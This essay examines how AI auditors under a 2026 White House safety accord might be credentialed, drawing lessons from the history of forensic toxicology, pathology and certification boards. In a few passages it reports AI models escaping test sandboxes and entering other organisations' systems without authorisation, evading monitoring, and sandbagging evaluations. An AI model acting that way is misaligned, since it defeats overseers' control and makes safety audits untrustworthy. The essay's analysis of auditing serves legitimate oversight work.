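# How a New Expert Specialty for Auditing AI Systems Could Be Credentialed and Trusted

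## What AI auditors do and why their qualifications are in question

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, regulators, investors and the public may all rely on that conclusion, though few of them could repeat the audit themselves. The occupation is new, and its practitioners come from several older fields and share no common training.

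This became a practical problem on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. It commits each company to four layers of control over its frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to computer systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives reports and sees that problems get fixed. As the fourth layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether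 the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Unlike the audit laws of Illinois and California, the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted the next day in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

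*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX had by then replaced xAI on the list of companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no date by which they must finish.

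Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check. The accord's test is whether controls operate "as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to setting up an internal team and hiring an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". This could mean that the auditor does the monitoring, but in Stan's list of deadlines only the internal team does. Monitoring a model for danger is a different job from judging whether a company's controls work, and it would make sense for a company to hire different people for each.

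The sharpest public criticism has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a provider of accredited AI assurance, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Another auditor asked for rules in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The commercial stake is explicit in the commentary's summary, according to which a credible market also "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut".

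Their interest is no reason to dismiss the complaint, because anyone can check it against the accord's wording. The clauses reproduced by Free Press Journal and in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) do not define "independent" or require any training, experience, method or prior approval. The proposed remedy deserves more caution, because requiring auditors to hold accreditation would benefit firms that already hold it, whether or not it made audits more accurate. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so they may yet define the term, but the definition would then come from the companies under audit.

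### Governance, security and model audits

People use "AI audit" for at least three kinds of work, and competence in one is weak evidence of competence in another.

A governance audit examines the organisation. Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model until a safety team has signed off on its biological-weapons tests. The auditor collects the records of recent releases, compares the sign-off and launch dates, and interviews the people who signed. This work requires skill in finding where a company's actions differed from its written policies. Such an audit might catch a case like the one Duball describes, in which the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper's evidence was internal email, which a governance auditor would need permission to see.

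Security auditors check whether intruders can break into a company's systems and, increasingly, whether the model can get out of them. An auditor might place a test program inside the sealed environment where a company tries out new models and see whether the program can reach the internet. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from such environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

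In a model audit, the auditor examines the AI system itself. If a developer claims that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a pathogen, the auditor needs tasks that would reveal such help, a way to score the answers, and a threshold set in advance. The auditor must also try hard to elicit the ability, since a capable model can fail a task when it is poorly prompted.

The people now doing this work divide along similar lines, though not neatly:

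- Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, work mainly on models.
- Accounting and security firms work mainly on governance and security. The accounting firm EY was advising boards on the accord by early November, in Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*.
- Government institutes, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities, largely by agreement with the developers.
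- Academics study models and company practices, often with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

Some offerings combine different kinds of assessment. Desai describes a joint product from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that sets a standard for AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security, with quarterly technical tests of the agents themselves. Repeating the tests is sensible because a software update can make earlier findings out of date.

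An evaluation is narrower than an audit. An AI evaluator designs and runs tests of what a system can do or tends to do, to produce a measurement, such as that a model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks. An auditor also needs a criterion to judge against. For example, the developer might have promised extra safeguards for any model that completed more than 50 of the tasks. The auditor would then check whether the score of 62 is credible and whether the safeguards exist, and conclude whether the company kept its promise. The evaluation is evidence for the audit, but the audit can be poor even when the evaluation is excellent, for instance if the auditor never checks the safeguards. A careful audit can also rely on a worthless measurement.

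The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not distinguish between the two roles. A company could apparently satisfy it with machine-learning researchers who have never examined a firm's internal controls, or with accountants who could confirm that a monitoring system is switched on but not whether it would detect a model that was evading it. Desai, who belongs to one of these groups, makes the fair point that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Technical evaluators know model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know controls and evidence.

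### One blood sample and five doubts

Older expert fields have terms for sorting out such questions, and a simple case shows what each one covers. Suppose police stop a driver who has been weaving between lanes. A nurse draws blood, and weeks later a laboratory reports that it contained methamphetamine. The driver denies taking it, and nobody in the courtroom can tell who is right by looking at the sample.

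One doubt is whether the analyst is qualified. Certification addresses this doubt by having a professional body confirm that an individual meets its requirements, usually through experience and an examination. A licence is permission from the state that a person or organisation must have to do the work. An analyst can be certified where no licence is required, and if a state's licensing requirements are easy to meet, it can license people whom no professional body would certify.

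Even the best analyst will test the wrong person's blood if the laboratory mixes up its tubes. Accreditation is a finding by an outside body that an organisation is competent for a stated range of work, and it covers whether a laboratory labels samples, maintains its instruments and keeps its records properly. It applies only to the stated range, so accreditation for measuring alcohol is not evidence that a laboratory is competent to work on methamphetamine.

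Laboratories commonly begin testing blood for a drug with a screening test, in which antibodies bind to a class of drugs. The antibodies sometimes also bind to similar molecules, including some found in cold medicines, so the laboratory confirms a positive screen with an instrument that separates the compounds in the blood and identifies each by the masses of its fragments. Knowing how far to trust either step requires validation, meaning experiments that show a method gives correct results for a stated purpose, under stated conditions, with known error. Here, experimenters add known amounts of the drug to drug-free blood, add similar compounds to other samples, and count the mistakes.

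A drug test can give a false positive, which reports a drug that is absent, or a false negative, which misses a drug that is present. The rates of these errors can mislead anyone who does not also know how common the drug is. If 100 of 1,000 samples contain methamphetamine, a hypothetical test that flags 5% of clean samples and misses 10% of the others would flag 45 clean samples and 90 with the drug. One third of the 135 positive results would be wrong, even though the test flags only 5% of clean samples. If only ten of the 1,000 samples contained the drug, about 50 of the roughly 59 positives would be wrong.

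A sound method can still be applied wrongly in a particular case. The evidence is in the case file, which should record whether the analyst ran a sample of clean blood and a sample of known content in the same batch, whether both gave the right reading, and whether a second analyst reviewed the data. A proficiency test adds indirect evidence. It checks an examiner or laboratory on a sample whose answer the tester knows, and it is blind if the examiner believes the sample is ordinary work. A good score shows that the laboratory usually gets such samples right, but not that it got this driver's sample right.

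The last doubt is about the analyst's motive, which no examination or inspection settles. A capable analyst with a valid method may still lean, perhaps without noticing, towards the answer that suits whoever pays for or requests the work. The safeguards are rules that separate the analyst from the interested party, disclosure of who is paying, and freedom to report an unwelcome result.

In a criminal case, a judge may have to consider several of these doubts together before the jury hears anything. Admissibility is whether a court allows evidence to be heard, which is separate from the evidence's weight, or how much the jury should believe it. Admissible evidence can still deserve little belief.

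The driver's questions also apply to the auditor that a company hires by 31 December. The accord's only relevant word is "independent", which concerns the auditor's motive, and the accord does not define it. The quoted clauses do not address the auditor's ability, the auditing firm's quality, the soundness of its methods or the checks on a particular audit. The board committee comes closest to a reviewer, but its members are directors of the company being audited.

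Desai's proposals would fill much of this gap. She asks for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of quality, but she does not ask for methods to be validated. Publishing a method helps others criticise it, but does not show that it can tell dangerous models from safe ones.

### Why compare AI auditing with forensic science

That omission is understandable in someone from the assurance profession, and it is a reason to look beyond financial auditing for a model. AI auditors can borrow a good deal from accountants' long experience with independence, competence and review. But hardly anyone doubts that comparing a ledger with bank statements can reveal a missing payment, whereas the basic techniques of AI auditing are in question. Forensic science has faced that problem for more than a century. Some of its methods held up, while courts accepted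 others for decades on little evidence.

AI auditors also resemble forensic analysts in that the people they report to cannot check their work. Judges and jurors must make serious decisions based on a forensic analyst's findings, and directors, officials and customers are in much the same position with an AI auditor's. In remarks quoted by Duball, Trump gave this difficulty as a reason for leaving companies to police themselves, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into the models because "They're very complex". But the difficulty can also be a reason not to leave companies to police themselves, because outsiders who cannot judge the work need some other basis for trusting the person who does it.

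Both kinds of expert also work with people who want a particular answer. Many American crime laboratories belong to police agencies, and defendants may hire their own experts. Desai imagines a similar situation in AI, where an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or presses for a narrower scope. The developer is usually also the client paying for the evaluation.

The comparison with toxicology laboratories has limits, some of them severe. An AI system, unlike a blood sample, may behave differently when it is being tested. It may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and this can make a dangerous ability look absent. A toxicology laboratory also sees thousands of samples containing the same few drugs, so it can count its errors and learn from them. An auditor of frontier models sees only a handful of systems a year, each unlike the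 last, and there may be no agreed answer to check the audit against.

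## How forensic medicine and toxicology became recognised specialties

Early toxicologists also lacked thousands of samples and well-understood errors. In the early nineteenth century, a doctor or pharmacist could testify about a poisoning without having handled such a case before, passed an examination or held public office. Much of the pressure for higher standards came from trials that went wrong in public.

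### Arsenic, the Marsh test and the Lafarge trial

Arsenic was the most widely used poison of the period. People bought it cheaply as rat poison, and it had no smell and little taste. Its symptoms resembled those of common illnesses, so most toxicologists came to regard chemical analysis as the best proof of poisoning, according to Bertomeu Sánchez's *Managing Uncertainty in the Academy and the Courtroom* (2013).

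The older chemical tests turned arsenic into a coloured solid, but other material from the stomach often precipitated with it. James Marsh, a chemist at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich, met this problem in 1832 as an expert witness against John Bodle, who was on trial for putting arsenic in his grandfather's coffee. Marsh found arsenic, but his yellow precipitate deteriorated and did not convince the jury. Bodle was acquitted and later confessed (Oesper Collections museum note, 2014).

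Marsh's solution, published in 1836, was to remove the arsenic from the stomach contents as a gas. He put zinc and dilute sulphuric acid in a glass tube, where they produced hydrogen, and added the stomach contents. Any arsenic combined with the hydrogen to form arsine gas, which bubbled out and left the rest behind. Marsh lit the escaping gas and held cold porcelain in the flame, where the arsine broke down and deposited a dark, shiny film of metallic arsenic. The chemist Carl Friedrich Mohr calculated that the test could detect one part of arsenic in 500,000.

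The arsenic film impressed juries because an expert could hand it round. Jurors could see what seemed to be the poison itself, instead of relying on his description of a colour change. In 1839, in front of about 1,200 students, Mateu Orfila, dean of the Paris medical faculty and the most famous toxicologist in France, tested the blood of a prisoner who had killed himself with arsenic. An 1840 journal article, *Poisoning with Arsenic*, declared the legal side of the subject "thoroughly solved".

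The Marsh test for arsenic was easy to get wrong. Antimony, which doctors then gave to make patients vomit, leaves a similar film, and the analyst needs a further test to tell the two apart. The zinc or acid used in the test may itself contain arsenic. Too large a flame heats the porcelain and drives the film off. Marsh's paper spread quickly across Europe, but analysts needed practice to do the test well.

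At the 1840 trial of Marie Lafarge for poisoning her husband Charles, experts reported conflicting findings. The first local experts used older methods and reported poison, although their tube had broken before they obtained any metallic arsenic. Experts from Limoges then ran the Marsh test and found nothing. The National Library of Medicine's *Toxicology on trial* reports that the two groups then tested organs from the exhumed body together and again found nothing, although an analysis of food Lafarge had prepared did show arsenic. The judge then sent for three experts from Paris, including Orfila, who reported arsenic in the body. Lafarge was sentenced to life in prison.

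*Poisoning by Arsenic*, an 1841 account of demonstrations that Orfila gave after the trial, attributed the failures of the nine earlier chemists to inexperience, since they had known the method in theory but had not practised it. This is plausible, because arsenic could be lost in many ways. But nobody had given both teams a sample of known content, so the court could not tell whether the local chemists were missing arsenic or the Parisians were introducing it. As a precaution, Orfila ran the apparatus for a quarter of an hour before adding the sample and checked that no spots appeared. This would reveal arsenic in the zinc or acid already in the bottle, but not in the chemicals he had used earlier to char the tissue.

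Orfila's own research gave grounds for that second worry. He had found arsenic in the bones of people who had not been poisoned, and he told the Lafarge court that this "normal arsenic" never occurred in the organs he had tested. In a sealed note to the Academy of Medicine dated 3 November 1840, weeks after the trial, he wrote that he had searched bones for a month without finding any, and that his sulphuric acid might have been impure. The note stayed sealed until July 1841, by which time committees of two academies had concluded that there was no evidence for normal arsenic.

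Orfila argued that no longer finding arsenic in healthy bodies strengthened his method, because defence lawyers could no longer attribute a positive result to nature. He was partly right, since arsenic in a liver is more suspicious if healthy bodies contain no detectable arsenic. But the change also meant that his procedure had been reporting arsenic in clean bones, for reasons he never discovered, and the same fault might have affected tests on a liver.

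Some contemporaries concluded that the law needed a better way of choosing experts. An anonymous British review of 1842, *On the Means of Detecting Arsenic in Cases of Poisoning, &c*, complained that English law presumed anyone connected with medicine competent to search for poison until shown otherwise. The reviewer endorsed a French proposal to send all such analyses to a single expert council, which would supposedly leave no risk of error. This was too hopeful, since a French council of 1840 would surely have included Orfila. His opponent François-Vincent Raspail, who testified for the defence in poisoning trials, pointed out that Orfila also helped to decide university appointments, so a provincial pharmacist who contradicted him might suffer for it later.

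### Coroners and their replacement in New York

The United States had a more basic weakness in the official who decided whether anyone examined the body at all. A coroner is a local official who inquires into violent, sudden or suspicious deaths. The office came from medieval England, and American voters usually elected their coroners. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Coroner vs. medical examiner*, candidates had to be citizens and local residents but needed no medical training. A medical examiner is an appointed physician who investigates the same deaths.

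In 1877, Massachusetts became the first state to replace its coroners with men "learned in the science of medicine", appointed by the governor. Overton-Hennessy and Brownlee note in *Charles Norris and the evolution of forensic medicine* (2026) that the law did not say what kind of medical education these men needed. It could hardly have done so, because no American body yet certified forensic pathologists, the doctors who examine the dead to establish how they died for legal purposes.

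New York kept its coroners for another forty years. Brooklyn, then a separate city, paid its coroners for each inquest, and in 1897 prosecutors charged them with false billing (Brownstoner, *The Corrupt Tale of the Last Coroners of the City of Brooklyn*). A jury convicted one of them, Coombs, who had used the names of people who had died of natural causes, many of them babies and children, to bill the city for inquests with invented jurors and witnesses.

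Leonard Wallstein, New York's commissioner of accounts, investigated the coroners' office in 1914 with help from the city's doctors. In his *Report on special examination of the accounts and methods of the office*, published the next year, he wrote that of the 65 men who had served as coroner since the five boroughs united in 1898, "not one was thoroughly qualified by training or experience" (quoted in Ptak, 2019). The coroners had included undertakers, saloon keepers and plumbers. Coroners with medical degrees could also be unfit. Overton-Hennessy and Brownlee describe a physician coroner, Patrick Riordan, who kept his job after being too drunk to find the bodies at a fatal train crash.

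The state legislature abolished New York City's office of coroner in April 1915. According to the New York Academy of Medicine, whose members had campaigned for the change, it took effect only in 1918 so that the elected coroners could finish their terms. Opponents argued that the law violated the state constitution, but a court rejected the argument in *Matter of Senior v. Boyle* (1917). The law gave the coroners' legal work to the district attorney and their detective work to the police, leaving the chief medical examiner only medical questions.

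Candidates for the post had to perform an autopsy as part of a civil service examination, so New York was testing practical competence four decades before any professional board did. The mayor, John Hylan, tried to have the candidates charged with a felony for the autopsy, and meanwhile gave the job to Riordan. State officials intervened, and after a month Hylan appointed Charles Norris, a pathologist who had studied in Vienna and Berlin.

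Norris was competent, but his position was insecure because the mayor could dismiss him and controlled his budget. He resigned twice over the budget and, by his own account, put $2,500 of his own money into the office each year.

### How Alexander Gettler built reference knowledge

Norris hired the chemist Alexander Gettler in 1918, and together they set up the country's first forensic toxicology laboratory, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Connecting the Dots*. The laboratory's great advantage was its steady supply of bodies, which let Gettler compare one poisoning with dozens of others. A professor whom the police consulted occasionally could not do this.

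He needed those comparisons because finding a poison in a body does not show that it caused the death. A toxicologist also has to know how much of the poison a fatal dose leaves behind, and where. In the 1920s and 1930s nobody had good figures for many common poisons.

One of them was cyanide gas, which landlords used to fumigate apartment buildings. It could seep from room to room and kill the neighbours, and Norris persuaded the authorities to ban the practice. In *The Toxicology of Cyanide* (1938), Gettler and his colleague J. Ogden Baine described giving three dogs lethal doses of cyanide through a stomach tube. When each dog died, they measured the cyanide remaining in its stomach and intestines and subtracted that from the dose to find how much the dog had absorbed.

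The three dogs died after 8, 21 and 155 minutes, having absorbed 17%, 24% and 72% of their doses, so the dog that died fastest still had most of the poison in its gut. An analyst therefore could not infer from a large amount of cyanide in the stomach that the victim had absorbed a lot, or rule out a fatal dose because little was there. Gettler and Baine also made dogs inhale the gas and measured the cyanide in their organs, and they analysed organs from people who had died of cyanide poisoning. Three dogs are too few to establish a fatal dose, and dogs may differ from people. The human cases partly made up for this, although the analyst seldom knew what the person had taken.

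Norris did something similar with guns, collecting them and studying the marks their powder left at different distances. In 1920 he concluded that the bridge player Joseph Elwell could not have shot himself, because the powder pattern on his forehead was too wide. The police doubted him, and six weeks passed before an Army expert on revolvers persuaded the district attorney to look for a murderer. Nobody ever solved the case.

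Because Gettler published his procedures, other laboratories could repeat and adapt them. Gettler and Arthur Tiber's method for measuring alcohol in the brain worked only on fresh tissue. Russell and Thienes's *Estimation of Ethanol in the Embalmed Brain* describes how the Los Angeles County laboratory adapted it for embalmed bodies. The analyst drives the alcohol out with steam, then oxidises it by heating the condensed liquid for 30 minutes with sulphuric acid and potassium dichromate.

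### From public offices to specialty boards

While Gettler ran his laboratory, Time magazine reported that police in almost every other big city had to take their poison cases to a medical school or a commercial laboratory.

The National Research Council, which organises scientific advice for the American government, compared the two systems in a 1928 bulletin, *The Coroner and the Medical Examiner*. It called the coroner's office an anachronism and recommended abolishing it and giving the medical work to a trained pathologist, with a staff competent in toxicology and other sciences and a salary high enough to attract capable people. The pay mattered because a young doctor had little reason to study forensic medicine while elected laymen held the jobs.

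Teaching came after the posts, with New York University choosing Norris in 1932 to lead a new programme in forensic medicine, which he modelled on his postgraduate training in Europe. Harvard built up a department of legal medicine during the same decade. Gettler taught in New York while working for the city, and several of his students went on to run laboratories elsewhere. As the number of practitioners grew, they formed their own organisations. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences dates from 1948 and its *Journal of Forensic Sciences* from 1956. The medical examiners' own association dates from 1965, according to the National Association of Medical Examiners' *Preliminary Report on America’s Medicolegal Offices* (2004).

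The American Board of Pathology began certifying pathologists in 1936 but did not certify any forensic pathologists until 1959. Forensic toxicologists had no board of their own until 1975, when the American Board of Forensic Toxicology was founded. Part of the reason is probably that most of them were chemists, so no existing medical board could simply add them as a branch.

Public posts came first in pathology and a method came first in toxicology, but credentials came last in both. Certification in pathology began 82 years after Massachusetts appointed its medical examiners and 41 years after New York opened its office. In toxicology, Gettler's laboratory came 82 years after Marsh's paper, and toxicologists founded their board 57 years after that. Credentials came last because a board cannot set a meaningful examination until there is an agreed body of knowledge to examine and enough experienced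 people to judge the answers. The knowledge and the people came largely from offices that handled the same kinds of case year after year.

The White House accord creates work for AI auditors before anyone has agreed on their methods or credentials. This is not odd, since Massachusetts did much the same for medical examiners in 1877. The kind of post may matter more. Norris and Gettler worked for the public, saw every suspicious death in the city and could publish what they learned. An auditor under contract to one developer sees only that developer's systems and may need its permission to publish anything. Such jobs could multiply for years without producing the shared knowledge that a credential would have to test.

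### Bernard Spilsbury and the authority of one expert

In England, forensic medicine had a famous expert before it had much tested knowledge. Bernard Spilsbury, a hospital pathologist, gave evidence in murder cases for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, from 1910 until shortly before his death in 1947. He was careful and performed thousands of post-mortems, but he published little of what he learned from them, so other pathologists had little data to check his opinions against.

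Spilsbury made his name at the trial of Hawley Crippen in 1910. Police had found human remains without a head or limbs in Crippen's cellar, and the prosecution had to show that they belonged to his wife Cora, who had a scar from an abdominal operation. Spilsbury testified that a mark on a piece of skin was such a scar. Defence experts said it was a fold. The jury believed Spilsbury, and Crippen was hanged. A century later, the American forensic biologist David Foran and colleagues extracted DNA from a microscope slide of the tissue. They reported that the DNA did not match that of Cora's relatives in the female line, and that the tissue came from a man.

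Their result casts serious doubt on the identification, though it does not clear Crippen. The result holds only if the genealogists found the right relatives and nobody contaminated the slide in a hundred years of handling.

The 1925 trial of Norman Thorne shows more about method. Thorne, a poultry farmer in Sussex, admitted dismembering and burying his fiancée, Elsie Cameron, but said he had found her hanged. Spilsbury found bruises, which he attributed to a beating, and saw no trace of a rope on her neck, but he had not examined the skin there under a microscope. Weeks later the defence pathologist Robert Brontë examined the exhumed body and reported marks on the neck that he thought consistent with hanging. The body had decayed further by then, so the two men did not examine quite the same evidence.

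The jury needed to know how reliably any pathologist could tell a rope mark from a natural crease, or a bruise from decay, but nobody had measured that. The jurors relied instead on Spilsbury's reputation, which the judge commended to them, and convicted Thorne within about half an hour. He was hanged that April. The *Law Journal* objected at the time that juries were treating Spilsbury as nearly infallible.

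Later reviewers have been harsher. In *Lethal Witness* (2007), the barrister and historian Andrew Rose argued that Spilsbury's dogmatism contributed to miscarriages of justice. In *Bruised Witness* (2011), the historians Ian Burney and Neil Pemberton focused more on method, using the Thorne case to show how uncertain the reading of bruises in a decaying body was, and how much depended on an expert's performance in court. Spilsbury may still have been right in most of his cases, but he left no record from which anyone could calculate how often.

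### Coroners and the shortage of forensic pathologists today

Nearly a century after the 1928 report, the United States has not carried out its main recommendation. More than half of the states keep coroners in at least some counties. A federal census in 2004 found about 2,000 offices investigating deaths, of which roughly 1,590, or 80%, were county coroners' offices. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, put the total number of offices at 2,071 as of 2022. Many coroners hire a forensic pathologist to perform autopsies, but an elected coroner with no medical training may still decide whether an autopsy takes place.

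Replacing every coroner with a doctor would require more forensic pathologists than the United States has. Time reported in November 2022 that about 750 were working full-time. Kathryn Pinneri, then president of the medical examiners' association, estimated that the country needed twice as many. Her association had a reason to press for more, but its job listings did show 55 vacancies on a single day, in a specialty that certified only about 40 people a year. The Pathologist more recently estimated that between 30 and 60 complete the training annually.

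A lack of training places only partly explains the shortage. A 2012 report hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, found 78 approved training posts in forensic pathology, of which 53 were funded and 42 were filled, leaving 11 funded posts empty. Trainees must first qualify in general pathology, and specialising further often leads to a public salary below what a hospital would pay. ASTHO's *Forensic Pathologist Shortages*, written for state health officials, attributes the shortage to student debt, low pay and the expectation of an excessive workload, as well as a lack of training programmes. At 40 new specialists a year, it would take almost 19 years to add the missing 750, even if nobody retired.

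## Certifying the individual expert

The few dozen American doctors who become forensic pathologists each year finish by passing an examination set by the American Board of Pathology. The law does not require the board's certificate, and the right to practise comes from a state medical licence.

### From medical school to a forensic certificate

The American Board of Pathology's *2024 Booklet of Information* requires a candidate to have a medical degree, a full medical licence, and several years of hospital training in general pathology, including at least 30 autopsies. An autopsy counts only if the trainee took part in all of it, from reading the history and dissecting the body to forming an opinion on the cause of death and reviewing the report with a senior doctor.

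After passing the general examination, the candidate spends twelve months in a forensic programme approved by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), where most of the supervised casework happens. ACGME (2023) proposed making the minimum of 200 autopsies a recommendation, so that programmes would judge competence instead of counting cases. It kept a firm maximum of 250, to balance trainees' work for the office against the teaching they receive. A programme with two or more trainees would need at least one more forensic pathologist than it has training places, and supervisors would base their feedback on watching the trainee work.

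The forensic examination comes next. The American Board of Pathology's *Forensic Pathology Content Specifications* (2024) lists 52 topics, including gunshot wounds, drug deaths and the law on certifying a death. The board adjusts scores for question difficulty. Candidates who fail may retake the examination at each sitting while they remain eligible. Once their eligibility ends, they need six more months of training.

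The board relies on the director of the training programme, who must confirm that the trainee is ready to work unsupervised. New York watched candidates perform an autopsy when it chose Charles Norris, but the board does not. Relying on the director is sensible, because someone who has seen a year of a trainee's cases can judge them better than an examiner who watches one autopsy. However, a director may be reluctant to fail someone they have taught for a year.

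An examination can also test only what the specialty's members believe. The list of topics includes human bite marks, which a pathologist does have to recognise. But a board could just as easily examine candidates on a method that does not work, and the best students would then learn that method most thoroughly.

According to the American Board of Pathology's *About Certification*, certificates issued since 2006 stay valid only if the holder keeps up with a continuing programme, while older ones last for life. The board can revoke a certificate for lying on the application, cheating, certain criminal convictions, serious unethical conduct or the loss of a medical licence through misconduct. The doctor has 60 days to appeal and can eventually bring a lawyer to a hearing before three trustees who took no part in the original ruling. The listed grounds for revocation are not exhaustive, but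 they do not include repeated wrong findings, and the board is evidently better placed to punish dishonesty than error.

### How toxicologists qualify

Forensic toxicologists don't need a medical degree or medical licence, so their board has to assess more for itself. The American Board of Forensic Toxicology's *General Qualifications* sets out three levels. A fellow needs a doctorate, and a diplomate needs a bachelor's degree. Both need substantial college chemistry and three years of full-time work in the field. An analyst can qualify with a bachelor's degree and one year of work, or with a two-year degree and two years of work.

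The level affects what the person may say in court. Analysts may explain how they ran a test but may not interpret the result. In the case of the weaving driver, an analyst could tell the jury how the instrument identified methamphetamine, but a diplomate or fellow would be needed to say whether the amount found could have affected his driving. Everyone the board certifies must also tell employers or customers which level they hold.

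Candidates for the two higher levels need three references. One must come from an immediate supervisor, and none may come from a director of the board, according to the American Board of Forensic Toxicology's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The board's *Professional Certification* (2020) describes the examination as a comprehensive written test that candidates who fail may retake once within a year. Certification involves no practical test and no equivalent of the pathologist's supervised year, so the board learns about candidates' bench work mainly from people who have worked with them.

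Toxicologists renew their certificates more often than older pathologists do. The American Board of Forensic Toxicology's *General Provisions* limit a certificate to five years, require the holder to document continuing education every year, and allow the board to suspend or revoke the certificate for cause.

### Who checks the certifiers

In 1995 a committee of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences reported that standards differed widely among forensic boards. The academy's response led to the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board, incorporated in 2000, which accredits organisations that certify forensic specialists. Forensic pathology falls under the American Board of Medical Specialties instead.

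The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (2019) uses its own standards, which it designed to include the procedural requirements of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. A certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17024 defines the competence it is certifying, examines candidates fairly, manages the conflict of interest between selling training and judging candidates, and handles complaints and appeals. The standard does not specify what a toxicologist should know, so a certifier could meet it with a secure, fair and well-documented examination based on bad science.

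Accredited certifiers submit annual reports and undergo a full reassessment every five years. The toxicology board has held accreditation since 2006, and the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2022) extended it for five years from March 2022. Ten certifiers held accreditation by about 2024, according to Khey and Bunch's *The Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board (FSAB)*.

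The independence of the checking is open to dispute. Khey and Bunch, who have both served as the board's president, call it a "disinterested, neutral, outside entity" but also describe its approach as "for us, by us", and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. All of the board's income comes from accreditation fees, and according to the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, accredited certifiers or existing directors nominate new directors. Khey and Bunch name the toxicologist Bruce Goldberger among its leaders, and in 2020 he was president of the toxicology board, which it accredits. He may well have stayed out of decisions about his own board, but the overlap shows how small the pool of suitable people is.

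The accreditation board considered sending forensic certifiers to a general accreditor instead, but decided that outsiders would not understand such small and unusual fields. This is a good reason to have forensic scientists judge the content of an examination, but a weaker reason to have them judge whether a certifier handles appeals properly, since an outsider can do that well.

No one accredits the forensic board itself. The board maintains that no body exists to do so, and it has planned to declare itself compliant with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, wanted more than this. In a document hosted by the Department of Justice, it recommended that certifiers use an accreditor that had signed an international recognition agreement, whose members evaluate one another. The commission knew of the board's programme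 but still wrote that accreditation of forensic certifiers "does not exist".

### The American College of Forensic Examiners

Because accreditation is voluntary, a certifier can do good business without it. In *No Forensic Background, No Problem*, published by ProPublica and *Frontline* in April 2012, Leah Bartos describes taking an online course from the American College of Forensic Examiners International (ACFEI). She was a journalism student with no background in forensic science when she paid $495 for the course in early 2011. She watched about 90 minutes of video, answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of ACFEI's study packets, and passed.

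Two days later, ACFEI asked for references, a résumé and her diploma. Less than an hour after she sent them, it told her she could call herself a Certified Forensic Consultant, without having contacted any of her references. Most of the test covered rules of evidence and courtroom procedure, but some of it needed only common sense, such as knowing that a witness should not cross their arms and joke with the jury.

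John Bridges, a former chief executive of ACFEI, said the failure rate on its examinations was below 1%. ACFEI's founder, Robert O'Block, first said that it kept no such figures, but after the story appeared the organisation gave a pass rate of 86%. O'Block also said that the course was entry-level and that only a judge could qualify an expert, but ACFEI had told customers on its website that the credential "contributes to the weight of an individual's testimony". In its published rebuttal, ACFEI called the criticism "terribly misguided".

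ACFEI could pass for a serious board because it had all the features of one that outsiders can see. It had "College" in its name, an examination, certificates and, with its sister organisations, about 20,000 members. Some members were famous, and the well-known pathologist Cyril Wecht chaired its advisory board. The US Navy had paid more than $8.5 million for sailors to earn credentials through a separate ACFEI-related programme. Other professional bodies accepted its courses as continuing education, though this did not mean they approved its examinations. A juror could not have told it from a demanding board without knowing who wrote the questions, how many people failed and whether anyone telephoned the referees.

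Courts seem mostly not to have noticed. In March 2010 a lawyer in Mississippi asked the pathologist Steven Hayne which board certifications he held, and his answer included forensic pathology and forensic medicine. The American Board of Pathology had certified him in general pathology but not forensic pathology, for which he relied on ACFEI and another organisation. The challenge ProPublica describes came from Innocence Project lawyers, who complained to the state's medical licensing board. Donald Shelton, a Michigan judge, told ProPublica that credentials were "often appealing shortcuts" and that jurors could not tell a scientific certifier from a diploma mill.

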